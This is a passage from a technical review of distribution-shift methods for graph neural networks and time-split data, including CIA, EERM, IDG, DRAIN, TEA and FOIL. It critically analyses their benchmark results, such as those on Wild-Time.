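where σ² is the variance of the disturbance across environments. With σ² = 1, a third of the total weight goes to the spurious feature. The two results are compatible because the network of Wu and colleagues also performs exactly one round, so s = k from the start.

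A more general theorem by Wu and colleagues links a lower variance of risks to a smaller upper bound on how much information the environment adds about the label once the representation is known. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* argues that this bound is loose, so lowering it does not necessarily reduce that information.

### Aligning nodes of the same class

The remedy in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* is to compare the representations of individual nodes as well as the losses. Its method, cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA), adds a penalty to the classification loss:

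λ · average distance between φ(i) and φ(j)

Here φ(i) is the network's representation of node i, and the average is over pairs of nodes with the same label from different environments. Two papers on the same subject but from different periods should have the same invariant features and different spurious ones, so the network can bring their representations closer by ignoring whatever differs between the periods.

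For the linear model, the paper proves that CIA removes the spurious feature and finds the right distance. The comparison with IRMv1 and VREx is not quite even, because this proof does use the classification loss. Without that loss, a network that gave every node the same representation would satisfy the alignment penalty perfectly. The proof also assumes that the pattern determining each class is the same in every environment.

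CIA needs environment labels, which single graphs often lack. A second version, CIA-LRA (for "localized reweighting alignment"), replaces them with information about the neighbours' classes. It aligns only nodes of the same class within a few links of each other, and before rescaling it weights each pair by

(difference in the mix of other classes among their neighbours) / (distance × difference in the share of their own class)

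For example, suppose that two machine-learning papers are two links apart. Among the neighbours of the first, 60% are on machine learning and 40% on statistics. Among those of the second, 50% are on machine learning and 50% on biology. The pair's weight is (0.4 + 0.5)/(2 × 0.1) = 4.5. If the second paper's other neighbours were on statistics instead of biology, the weight would be 0.1/(2 × 0.1) = 0.5. The weighting is based on the idea that neighbours from other classes tend to carry the spurious information, while neighbours from the same class carry the invariant information. The most useful pairs therefore have different neighbours from other classes but similar proportions of neighbours from their own class. CIA-LRA also learns a mask that weakens unhelpful edges.

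These are the average accuracies in per cent on node-level tasks from the GOOD benchmark, with six tests in each column:

| Method | GAT, covariate shift | GAT, concept shift | GCN, covariate shift | GCN, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| IRM | 57.6 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| VREx | 58.5 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| GroupDRO | 58.1 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| CIA | 59.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
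| CIA-LRA | 61.9 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

CIA made a consistent but modest gain, with an average 0.9 to 1.9 points above ERM's, 1.0 to 2.1 above IRM's and 0.8 to 1.2 above VREx's. CIA-LRA did better, at 2.3 to 4.6 points above ERM, although much of its lead comes from two of the four datasets, CBAS and WebKB. On CBAS, which is synthetic, it gained 4 to 12 points. On WebKB, whose environments are universities, it gained 4 to 9 points, but some methods' scores varied by more than eight points between runs. On Arxiv, the largest dataset, it never gained more than 1.5 points.

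The paper also varied the number of message-passing rounds in an ordinary GCN. On one test with the citation network Cora, where the environments differ in how many links the nodes have, ERM scored 55.8% with the usual three rounds and 59.0% with one. CIA scored 56.8% and CIA-LRA 58.4% with three rounds. This supports the claim that the distance matters, but it also means that a simpler network did more for accuracy here than either remedy. (On the concept-shift version of the same test, CIA-LRA was still ahead by 0.8 points.)

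Too much alignment can also reduce accuracy. In a four-class toy problem, a strong penalty (λ = 0.5) reduced CIA's accuracy to chance (25%) after about 50 epochs. The network had removed most of the spurious information, but it had also made the invariant features nearly identical within each class. CIA-LRA avoided this collapse because it aligns fewer pairs. On Arxiv, however, CIA-LRA took between 2 and 38 times as long as ERM to reach its best test accuracy, for instance 1,248 seconds against 74.

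### Creating environments by editing the graph

CIA-LRA does without environments, whereas Wu and colleagues try to create them. Their method, explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM), starts from a single graph and trains K generators, each of which adds and removes edges to produce an altered copy. If Lₖ is the model's loss on copy k, the GNN minimises

Var(L₁, …, L_K) + (β/K) · Σₖ Lₖ

while the generators try to make the variance as large as possible. The penalty is that of VREx, except that β multiplies the average loss instead of the variance, so a smaller β means a stronger penalty. An edge is either present or absent, which leaves the generators without an ordinary gradient to follow. They learn by reinforcement instead, with higher rewards for edits that spread the losses further apart.

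The edited copies keep the original labels. If the edges help to determine the labels, as they do in the data model above, some of the edits make those labels wrong. The generators also do not change the node features, so they can change a spurious feature's influence only by changing which nodes exchange it. *Graphs Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to features. Its method, GLIDER, separates each node's features into a part that reflects its class and a part that reflects its environment, and replaces the second part with random values. It then edits the edges much as EERM does and keeps the variance penalty, so the concern the theorem raises about VREx applies to both methods.

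Wu and colleagues tested EERM on graphs with artificial spurious features, on social networks and on data split by time. In the artificial tests, EERM beat ERM, and removing the spurious features reduced its training accuracy much less. On one set of social networks, from American universities, the models chose between two labels. EERM beat ERM in eight of nine comparisons there, but neither method exceeded 57% accuracy, and the largest gain was from 50.2% to 53.8%.

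Elliptic, one of the datasets split by time, is a series of snapshots of Bitcoin transactions. Each node is a transaction, each edge is a flow of payment, and the task is to find the illicit transactions. The snapshots share no nodes, as Wu and colleagues note in their slides, so the model has to judge new transactions each time. Wu and colleagues trained on five snapshots, validated on the next five and tested on the remaining 33. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of illicit transactions that the model finds with the share of the transactions it flags that are illicit. EERM improved the score by an average of 9.6% with GraphSAGE and 10.0% with GPR-GNN, two types of GNN.

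Both EERM and ERM performed much worse late in the test period, when the closure of a dark market changed the pattern of transactions, and ERM's performance fell more. Wu and colleagues conclude that the learning method affects how well a model generalises to new data, but that the training data limit how well it can do so. Nothing in the first five snapshots could have indicated that the market would close.

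In the other test over time, they trained on arXiv papers from before 2011 and predicted the subjects of later ones. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Network and method | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ERM | 42.1 | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.6 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| GPR-GNN, ERM | 47.3 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| GPR-GNN, EERM | 49.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 |

EERM clearly improved accuracy with GraphSAGE only in the last period, while with GPR-GNN it added about three points in every period. Switching from GraphSAGE to GPR-GNN raised ERM's accuracy by about five points, more than EERM added to either network.

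These experiments compared the method only with ERM. On Elliptic, ordinary VREx could have used the five training snapshots as environments. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the generators were needed.

Later tests were less favourable to EERM. In the GOOD experiments of *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, it did worse than ERM in 12 of 16 comparisons and ran out of memory on Arxiv. EERM needs a lot of memory because each generator learns a value for every pair of nodes, or 2.5 billion values for a graph of 50,000 nodes. To save memory and time, the experiments used seven generators instead of the benchmark's usual ten, and one adversarial step instead of five, which may have understated EERM's performance.

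The same paper replaced the VREx penalty inside EERM with CIA. Accuracy rose from 47.3% to 57.3% on Cora with environments based on the number of links, and from 57.8% to 62.4% with environments based on words, but hardly changed on WebKB. This is better evidence against the variance penalty than the theorem alone, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But CIA without the generators was even more accurate on all the datasets tried, so the artificial environments seem to have lowered accuracy overall.

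### Extracting the part of the graph that matters

The theorem about gathering distances does not cover graph-level tasks. A popular approach to these tasks is to look for the part of the graph that determines the label. For example, a molecule's toxicity may depend on one small group of atoms, while the rest of the molecule varies between chemical families.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that many such methods share, including DIR, CIGA and GSAT. One GNN, the *extractor*, computes a representation of every node and scores each edge from the representations of the two nodes it connects. The scores determine which edges count towards a *subgraph*, and a second network predicts the label from that subgraph. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the extractor keeps a fixed share of the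 edges, commonly half.

The methods differ mainly in how they train the extractor to select the causal part. Qiu and colleagues place DIR and CIGA in the tradition of IRM. These methods look for a subgraph whose relation to the label holds across environments, and they need environment labels, a way to infer them, or assumptions about how environments affect the graph. GSAT instead uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the subgraph can carry about the whole graph, so the extractor has to keep the most predictive parts. GSAT needs no environment labels, but spurious parts can also be highly predictive.

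Qiu and colleagues drop IRM-style penalties altogether. They assume that the causal subgraph changes less between environments than the rest of the graph, and they look for a sign of that stability inside the network. When they rewired a growing share of the edges in their test graphs, both the accuracy and the length (or *norm*) of the network's representations fell. Their explanation is that a trained network responds strongly to only a few directions in its input, and unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with them. Their method, IDG, therefore trains the extractor to minimise

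classification loss − λ₁ · log(norm of the subgraph's representation) + λ₂ · (a term that pushes each edge score towards 0 or 1)

With the paper's setting of λ₁ = 0.1, doubling the norm lowers the loss by about 0.07. The second network minimises only the classification loss, and the two networks train alternately. The data must come from several environments, but the graphs don't need environment labels.

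Qiu and colleagues prove that the causal subgraph shifts least between environments, but one of their assumptions is that environments mostly change the other parts, so the theory behind IDG partly assumes what it proves. A large norm also indicates that an input is familiar, which doesn't make it causal, since a spurious pattern that is common throughout the training data could be familiar too.

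In their experiments, IDG had the best score in all but two tests. DIR, which has the same basic design, did worse than ERM in 12 of 13. These are the results on three of the datasets, along with those of IDG without the norm term (accuracy in per cent for the first two, and for the third the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance):

| Dataset | ERM | DIR | IDG without norm term | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
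| Coloured MNIST, as graphs | 27.8 | 26.2 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| Twitter posts, as graphs | 57.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| EC50 drug data, split by assay | 67.4 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The norm term helps on all three datasets, but more than half of IDG's gain over ERM remains without it. Adding the term to an ordinary GNN trained with ERM changed its scores by less than a point. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extractor and how it is trained, although DIR's scores show that an extractor alone is not enough.

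Qiu and colleagues could also check the subgraphs directly on Motif, a synthetic dataset in which each graph combines a motif that determines the label with a base that does not. When the type of base changed between training and test, IDG's extractor found 44% of the motif's edges, compared with 40% without the norm term. When the size of the graphs changed, it found 30%, and about two thirds of the edges it selected were outside the motif. IDG's accuracy in these two tests was 82.5% and 73.2%, compared with 63.8% and 53.5% for ERM, so a method can predict much better than ERM while missing most of the subgraph it is meant to find.

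## The case for modelling change over time

Like IRM and VREx, the graph methods are designed to find a relation between input and label that stays the same in every environment, but some useful relations change. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The risk associated with a given income or profession changes as society changes, and a bank that discarded every such feature might have little left to predict with. The alternative is to let the model change too, and to estimate its next state using the order of the years, which IRM, VREx and GroupDRO ignore.

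### A coefficient that drifts

A constructed example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that

Y = θx + noise

where x has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise is equally large every year. The coefficient θ is 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 in five training years and 1.5 in the test year. Each training year is one environment with unlimited data. The model predicts bx, so training only has to choose b, and the squared error in any year exceeds the noise by (b − θ)².

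| Method | Chosen b | Excess error in the test year |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| GroupDRO | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| VREx, any β | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0 | 2.25 |
| IRMv1, local minimum | about 1.18 | 0.10 |
| Fit to the last year only | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| Trend continued | 1.5 | 0 |

ERM gives b = 1.2, the average of the five coefficients. GroupDRO minimises the largest yearly risk, which comes from the first or last year, so it gives the point halfway between their coefficients, also 1.2. For VREx, the variance of the risks is 0.08(b − 1.2)² + 0.00028, which is smallest at 1.2 too, so β makes no difference. This exact agreement depends on the even spacing of the coefficients. Even without that spacing, no weighted average of the training risks with non-negative weights can favour a b above 1.4, the largest coefficient. None of the three objectives depends on the order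 of the years.

The IRMv1 gradient in each year is 2b(b − θ). Since θ differs between years, only b = 0 makes every gradient zero. The penalty is proportional to b²[(b − 1.2)² + 0.02], which rises from zero at b = 0 to a peak near b = 0.62, then falls to a second minimum near b = 1.18. Once λ exceeds about 12.5, the total loss is lowest at a value of b close to zero. However, if training starts from the ERM solution and a strong penalty is applied late, b would probably settle near 1.18, because gradient descent would have to climb over the peak to reach the lower minimum.

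Ignoring x can make sense if θ could take any value, because doing so predicts better than b = 1.2 whenever θ falls below 0.6. But few forecasters would expect θ to fall that low after a steady rise from 1.0 to 1.4.

A second version of the example adds a stable feature s, independent of x, with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1 in every year. ERM, GroupDRO and VREx learn the coefficient of s exactly and still give x a weight of 1.2, so their excess error stays at 0.09. A strong IRMv1 penalty now gives s a weight of 1 and x a weight of 0, which is a more useful predictor than before. The local minimum also disappears, because training can temporarily raise the weight on s as it lowers the weight on x. IRM works as intended here, but its excess error is still 2.25 because the predictor ignores x. A model that followed the trend would use both features and have no excess error.

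### Learning a path through the training years

*Temporal domain generalisation* methods train on a sequence of periods and then predict for a later one without any data from it. The simplest approach is to give the network the date t as an extra input, making its output F(x, t). But the network can then learn a separate rule for each training year, with nothing to connect those rules to the next year.

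Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, connect them with a method called gradient interpolation (GI). It minimises

ℓ(y, F(x, t)) + λ · max over δ of ℓ(y, F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t)

where δ is limited to a short window around zero. The second term starts from the prediction at a nearby date, extends it to t in a straight line, and compares the result with the true label. Training searches for the δ that gives the largest error. In the constructed example, a network whose coefficient grew by 0.1 a year would do well on this term, while one whose coefficient jumped about between the training dates would do badly.

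Nasery and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, training on periods 0, 1 and 2 and testing on period 3. One feature agreed with the label 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in the three training periods and 90% in the test. A second agreed 60% of the time throughout. Each of the others was almost perfect in a single period and useless in the rest. A network that received the date but trained with ERM got 99% right in training and 49.5% in the test, because it relied on the short-lived features. A method that learns a representation independent of time scored 50.5% in the test. GI scored 70.9%, which is above the 60% available from the stable feature that an ideal IRM predictor would use, but well below the 90% available from the drifting feature.

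Bai and colleagues go further and predict the network's weights. Their method, DRAIN, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it takes in the weights from the previous period and generates a new set, and training adjusts it so that each set works well in its own period. After the last training period, it runs for one more step. Here are the results that Bai and colleagues give, as error rates in per cent for the first three datasets and mean absolute errors for the last two:

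| Dataset | ERM, pooled | Last period only | GI | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 18.6 | 17.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 25.8 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Popularity of online news | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| House prices | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Energy use of appliances | 10.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Both methods clearly improve on pooling where the drift is strong. The news data drift little, so modelling the change only adds error and pooling does better. Much of GI's advantage comes from the date input alone. Nasery and colleagues trained the same time-aware network with ERM and got error rates of 10.3% on the rotated digits and 18.5% on electricity demand, which closes about three quarters of the gap between pooled ERM and GI.

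A third method, LSSAE, treats covariate shift and concept shift separately. *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2022) describes each period with three hidden variables: one that never changes, one that tracks changes in the inputs, and one that tracks changes in the labels. Recurrent networks learn how the last two change over time. To classify future data, the model combines the unchanging features with its forecast of the label variable.

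On five datasets with covariate shift, LSSAE averaged 70.3%, against 62.1% for ERM and 60.6% for IRM. On three datasets with concept shift, LSSAE averaged 58.9%, against 55.5% for ERM and 56.8% for IRM. The whole gain under concept shift comes from one dataset, a simulated problem in which the boundary between the classes is a circle that gradually moves and changes size. LSSAE scored 44.8% on it, against 34.0% for ERM and 38.5% for IRM. On real records of electricity supply, LSSAE and ERM both scored about 71%.

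### Larger models and longer cycles

Predicting every weight takes a great deal of computation as networks grow. According to Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, GI's fine-tuning stage takes 400 GPU hours per pass through the data. Their method, TEA, first trains a model on all the periods, then fine-tunes it on each period in turn, from the latest to the earliest, keeping the changes small, to produce one "expert" per period. TEA summarises the experts' weights with a few numbers, forecasts those numbers for the future period, and averages the experts, with those closest to the forecast counting more. TEA takes about a third longer to train than ERM.

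These are the average accuracies in per cent over the future periods:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | GI | LSSAE | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 88.5 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Rotated digits | 92.1 | 85.1 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 59.8 | 54.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 62.5 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 81.2 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 83.2 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 63.2 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 39.4 | 67.0 |
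| News headlines | 71.5 | 70.3 | 66.3 | – | 72.1 |
| Scientific papers | 52.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 | – | 55.2 |

GI and LSSAE beat ERM on the portraits but did worse than ERM on every other dataset. The comparison is unfair to GI on the five larger datasets, where Liu and colleagues could apply it only to the final layer and without fine-tuning. LSSAE had no such restriction on the image datasets, yet it did even worse than GI.

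TEA beat ERM on every dataset, but this is weaker evidence for modelling trends than it seems. The weights in its average are never negative, so the average could not go beyond 1.4 in the constructed example. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the training periods, TEA still scored 95.5% on the portraits and 60.9% on the satellite images. Nearly all of the gain on the portraits therefore came from fine-tuning and averaging, but more than half of the gain on the satellite images depended on the order. Just fine-tuning the pooled model on the latest period raised the average score over all seven datasets from 72.7% to 74.1%, compared with 75.8% for the full method.

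Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, keep the idea of a path through the weights but make the moving part tiny. Their method, LoTiC, starts from a pretrained model and writes the change to each weight matrix as

ΔW(t) = B · F(t) · A

The matrices A and B are the same at all dates, and only the small square matrix F(t) changes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an 8 by 8 F(t), A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, while F(t) contains 64. In the main version, F(t) is the matrix exponential of t times a learned matrix, which describes smooth growth, decay or rotation.

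LoTiC ranked first in 14 of 15 settings, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In a problem where two crescent-shaped classes rotate steadily, an 8-billion-parameter model classified over 97% of future points correctly after 15 training periods. That problem is close to ideal for LoTiC, which is built to continue a rotation. But LoTiC also led in nine of ten settings with real data, which included news headlines, scientific papers and the writing of news stories.

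A method that assumes smooth change in one direction will fail near the turning point of a cycle. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the path of the weights as a sum of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ is a complex number. The real part of λ sets how fast the term grows or decays, and the imaginary part sets how fast it oscillates. The method accepts unevenly spaced dates and learns to discount rapid fluctuations, which may reflect only the noise in a single period.

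### Ordinary training with more weight on recent data

A more cautious approach keeps ERM but counts recent examples more heavily. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, work out how much more. They minimise

Σₖ βₖ · (average loss k periods before the target)

where the weights βₖ are non-negative and sum to one.

Their theory assumes that the distribution changes through many small random shifts. Imagine dividing all possible examples into m bins. In each period, a random factor with an average of 1 multiplies the usual probability of each bin. The factors W are correlated over time, so neighbouring periods resemble each other, but there is no trend. With equal numbers of examples per period, the expected excess risk is then proportional to

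E[(W_next − Σₖ βₖWₖ)²] + r · Σₖ βₖ²

The first term measures how badly the weighted past matches the next period. The second is sampling noise, where r is the number of bins divided by the number of examples per period. The sum of squared weights is 0.2 with equal weights on five periods, but 1 with all the weight on the latest period, so relying on the latest period alone makes the noise large when data are scarce.

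Pooling all the data equally is a special case, which is best when sampling noise dominates. If sampling noise is negligible and each period depends directly only on the one before, with correlation φ, then over a long window of K periods the latest should get a weight of φ + (1 − φ)/K and each of the others (1 − φ)/K. A slightly richer model of the correlations gives another familiar rule, in which weights decline exponentially with age. With φ = 0.8, the formula would give the latest of the five years in the constructed example a weight of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. These weights lead to b = 1.36 and an excess error of about 0.02, which is much better than ERM but slightly worse than using the last year alone. Jeong and colleagues intend the method for the random changes that remain after a forecaster has dealt with trends and seasons.

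In their first test, they took networks that others had trained on the yearbook portraits and refitted a model on each network's final features, using the new weights. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for ERM and from 78.0% to 80.2% for IRM, but GroupDRO stayed at about 76%. Before refitting, the best network was one trained incrementally, at 81.9%. The ERM scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs, and they did not compare the results with refitting on equal weights, so the gain from the weights themselves is uncertain.

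The second test was to predict the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, with a linear model updated every week. The estimated weights gave clearly lower errors than pooling or using only the latest ten weeks, but did no better than ordinary exponential weights (p = 0.57), which they closely resembled. The theory helps to explain why exponential weighting, a common rule of thumb, works.

### The reply from invariant learning

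Supporters of invariance can answer that a drifting relation may hide a stable one. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, argue that forecasts go wrong because the inputs omit things that affect the outcome, such as a new epidemic or a change of policy. Call these influences Z. Even if the label depends on the invariant features X_I and on Z in the same way everywhere,

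Pᵉ(Y | X_I) = Σ_z P(Y | X_I, z) · Pᵉ(z | X_I)

still changes when Z is more common in some environments than in others. Influenza outbreaks, for example, are more frequent in winter. IRM and VREx then have no invariant relation to find.

The FOIL method assumes that within one forecast window the hidden influences only multiply the outcome by a constant and add another constant. It computes a loss by standardising the true and predicted values separately, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and comparing the results. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the forecast is 1, 2 and 3, this loss is zero because both series have the same standardised values.

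FOIL then infers the environments by training several prediction layers on the same representation and assigning each window to the layer that predicts it best. A majority vote among neighbouring windows keeps the environments continuous in time. The final objective adds together the average standardised loss, the ordinary loss, and the variance of the standardised loss across environments. The model learns level and scale from the ordinary loss, and the variance term is VREx's penalty.

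Liu and colleagues compared FOIL with the three objectives, for which they cut the training data into two to ten segments of equal length. They also tested RevIN, a simpler correction that standardises each input window and restores its level and scale in the forecast. These are the mean squared errors 96 steps ahead with a forecasting network called Informer:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | RevIN | FOIL |
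|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.782 | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Transformer temperature 1 | 0.965 | 0.495 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.108 | 0.088 |
| Transformer temperature 2 | 3.070 | 2.910 | 3.238 | 3.192 | 0.236 | 0.210 |

RevIN removed 78% to 92% of ERM's error without using environments, by following the current level of the series. FOIL lowered the remaining error by 11% to 20%. Removing the standardised loss from FOIL raised the error more than removing the environments did. Inferring environments without the vote among neighbours was worse than having none. On the same tasks, PatchTST, a newer forecasting network, had errors of 0.142, 0.061 and 0.156 with ordinary training, and 0.107, 0.056 and 0.140 with FOIL. The invariance penalty may contribute something, but most of the improvement comes from correcting for drift first.

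In the constructed example, θ multiplies x by the same amount all year, so standardising the label would remove most of the drift and leave a nearly invariant relation. Predicting the actual values in the test year would still require the multiplier, 1.5, which the invariant relation does not contain.

### When extrapolation fails

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested the most direct way of continuing a trend: adding α times the weights' change since the previous period to the latest weights. With α = 1, this gives exactly 1.5 in the constructed example. On real tasks, including language modelling, news summaries and the yearbook portraits, it did worse than keeping the latest model, and no other method they tried beat the latest model consistently. For the news summaries, they even chose α using future data, which would not be available in a real forecast.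 The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, and a negative value moves the weights back towards the older ones.

Part of the trouble is specific to neural networks. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, so the difference between their weights may reflect little about how the data changed. Starting each period's training from the previous period's weights helped, but not enough. Madaan and colleagues considered DRAIN and similar methods too computationally demanding to run at this scale, so their results are stronger evidence against straight-line extrapolation of weights than against the whole field.

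They also point out that most public datasets have too few periods. The headlines dataset in the TEA experiments has just four training periods. The constructed example shows why this matters when data are limited. Suppose the estimate of each year's coefficient has error variance v. A straight line fitted to all five estimates and extended to the sixth year has an expected excess error of 1.1v. Using the last year alone gives 0.01 + v, and averaging the five years gives 0.09 + 0.2v. All three equal 0.11 when v is 0.1, and with noisier estimates the plain average is best. A line through only the last two years has an expected excess error of 5v, which is lower than using the last year alone only if v is below 0.0025.

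Even perfect estimates do not help if the trend stops. LSSAE did slightly worse than ERM (60.8% against 61.5%) on a simulated dataset in which all the labels flip at the sixth of 24 periods, and Qin and colleagues suggest that it cannot handle such an abrupt change. These are the excess errors in the constructed example for three possible test years:

| θ in the test year | Trend continued (b = 1.5) | Last year (b = 1.4) | ERM, GroupDRO, VREx (b = 1.2) | Strong IRMv1 (b = 0) |
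|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5: the trend continues | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.25 |
| 1.3: the trend turns back | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.69 |
| −1.0: the relation reverses | 6.25 | 5.76 | 4.84 | 1.00 |

Following the trend works best in the first case and worst in the last, where ignoring x does the least harm. The five training years are the same in all three cases, so choosing between these methods requires knowing from some other source why θ has been rising.

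## Do the three objectives beat ERM on data split by time?

IRM and GroupDRO have seldom beaten ERM on data split by time, and on two large datasets they did much worse. VREx has had fewer tests, with similar results. The broadest comparison is Wild-Time, in which Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. It has six tasks from five datasets and includes IRM and GroupDRO but not VREx. These are the average scores over the test years, with the standard deviation over three random seeds in brackets:

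| Task | Training years | Test years | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 79.50 (6.23) | 80.46 (3.53) | 77.06 (1.67) |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 54.07 (0.25) | 45.00 (1.18) | 43.87 (0.55) |
| Readmission to hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 61.33 (3.45) | 56.53 (3.36) | 56.12 (4.35) |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 72.89 (8.96) | 76.16 (6.32) | 76.88 (4.74) |
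| News category from headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 70.42 (1.15) | 70.21 (1.05) | 69.53 (0.54) |
| Subject of arXiv papers from titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 45.94 (0.97) | 35.75 (0.90) | 39.06 (0.54) |

The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for predictions of death in hospital, which are scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.

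The environments are sliding windows of time. For example, with eleven years of satellite images and a three-year window, the first environment is 2002–2004, the second 2003–2005 and the ninth 2010–2012. Yao and colleagues chose the model settings on held-out data from the training years. They split the training years from the test years where ERM's performance dropped most, which should favour the alternatives to ERM if it favours any method.

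On the satellite images and arXiv titles, IRM and GroupDRO scored 7 to 10 points below ERM. Each gap is at least seven times the larger of the two standard deviations, so variation between random seeds cannot explain it. GroupDRO also did worse in the worst case, scoring 36.6% in the hardest test year for satellite images, against 46.0% for ERM.

The differences on the portraits and headlines are within the noise. On readmission, the deficits of about 5 points are only slightly larger than one standard deviation. That task may also be a poor test of change over time. When Yao and colleagues added data from the test years to ERM's training set, accuracy on the other five tasks rose by roughly 4 to 18 points, but on readmission it fell from 61.3% to 57.2%.

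### The lead on hospital deaths

Predicting deaths in hospital is the only task where IRM and GroupDRO both beat ERM, by 3.3 and 4.0 points. But the three ERM runs have a standard deviation of 8.96 points, so their average has a standard error of about 5.2 points, which is larger than either lead. Three other methods in the benchmark, CORAL, LISA and mixup, also beat ERM on this task, but the five comparisons are not independent because they all use the same three ERM runs. A single bad run would make all five methods look better.

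Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30% of the data from each training year instead of 90%. IRM and GroupDRO were again about 2 points ahead, with standard deviations of 7.6 to 10.1 points across the three methods. These experiments are too noisy to show whether the gain is real.

### Why the satellite and arXiv scores fell

If IRM or GroupDRO had given up a shortcut, it should have lost accuracy on the training years and gained it back later. The scores on held-out data from the training years show the first half of this exchange without the second:

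| Task and period | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, training years | 58.07 | 46.60 | 46.57 |
| Satellite images, test years | 54.07 | 45.00 | 43.87 |
| arXiv titles, training years | 53.78 | 46.30 | 49.78 |
| arXiv titles, test years | 45.94 | 35.75 | 39.06 |

On the satellite images, the two methods lose less accuracy between the periods than ERM does, but they start more than 11 points lower. On the arXiv titles, they also start lower, and they lose more accuracy than ERM, nearly 11 points compared with 8.

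Part of the satellite loss probably comes from how the experiment sampled the data. For IRM and GroupDRO, Yao and colleagues drew equally often from each window, however many images it held. The years 2010–2012, the closest to the test years, contain 74% of the training images. If all nine windows count equally, those years supply only about 28% of the images drawn for IRM and GroupDRO. Over the 3,000 training steps of 64 images each, ERM would use each recent image about two and a half times on average, while IRM and GroupDRO would use each recent image less than once and each older image about seven times.

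The experiments with different windows are consistent with this explanation:

| Windows for the satellite images | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, overlapping | 45.00 | 43.87 |
| Two years, overlapping | 48.50 | 45.17 |
| Not overlapping | 49.67 | 48.67 |

Without overlapping windows, both methods closed about half of their gap to ERM but remained 4 to 5 points behind. On most of the other tasks, overlapping windows worked better. On arXiv titles, removing the overlap raised IRM by 3.1 points and lowered GroupDRO by 3.0. On the portraits, shortening the window from five years to four lowered GroupDRO from 77.1% to 72.8%. An arbitrary choice about where one environment ends can therefore shift results by as much as most of the differences in the benchmark.

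A smaller effective dataset cannot fully explain why the objectives score below ERM. With a third of its usual data, ERM scored 50.6% on the satellite images, above IRM's best result with the full data. On arXiv titles, the same cut left ERM's score unchanged at 46.1%, so a shortage of examples probably did not cause the objectives' lower scores there.

Tuning is harder to rule out. The IRM penalty weight was 1 on all six tasks, whereas the Coloured MNIST experiments used 10,000 or more, so Wild-Time does not show what a strong penalty would do. A weak penalty would normally leave IRM close to ERM, so a gap of 9 or 10 points looks more like a result of the training set-up than of the invariance constraint. The satellite results also hint at this, since eight methods, including incremental training and self-supervised learning, all scored between 43.9% and 45.0%. Such different methods are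 unlikely to share a flaw, but they could all have been trained too little.

Other results on the same data suggest that the deficit is real but usually smaller. On the satellite images, IRM trailed ERM by 2.3 points in WILDS and by 4.9 in the TEA experiments. Results on the portraits are less consistent. IRM beat ERM in the TEA experiments but trailed it among the networks that Jeong and colleagues refitted.

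### Incremental training

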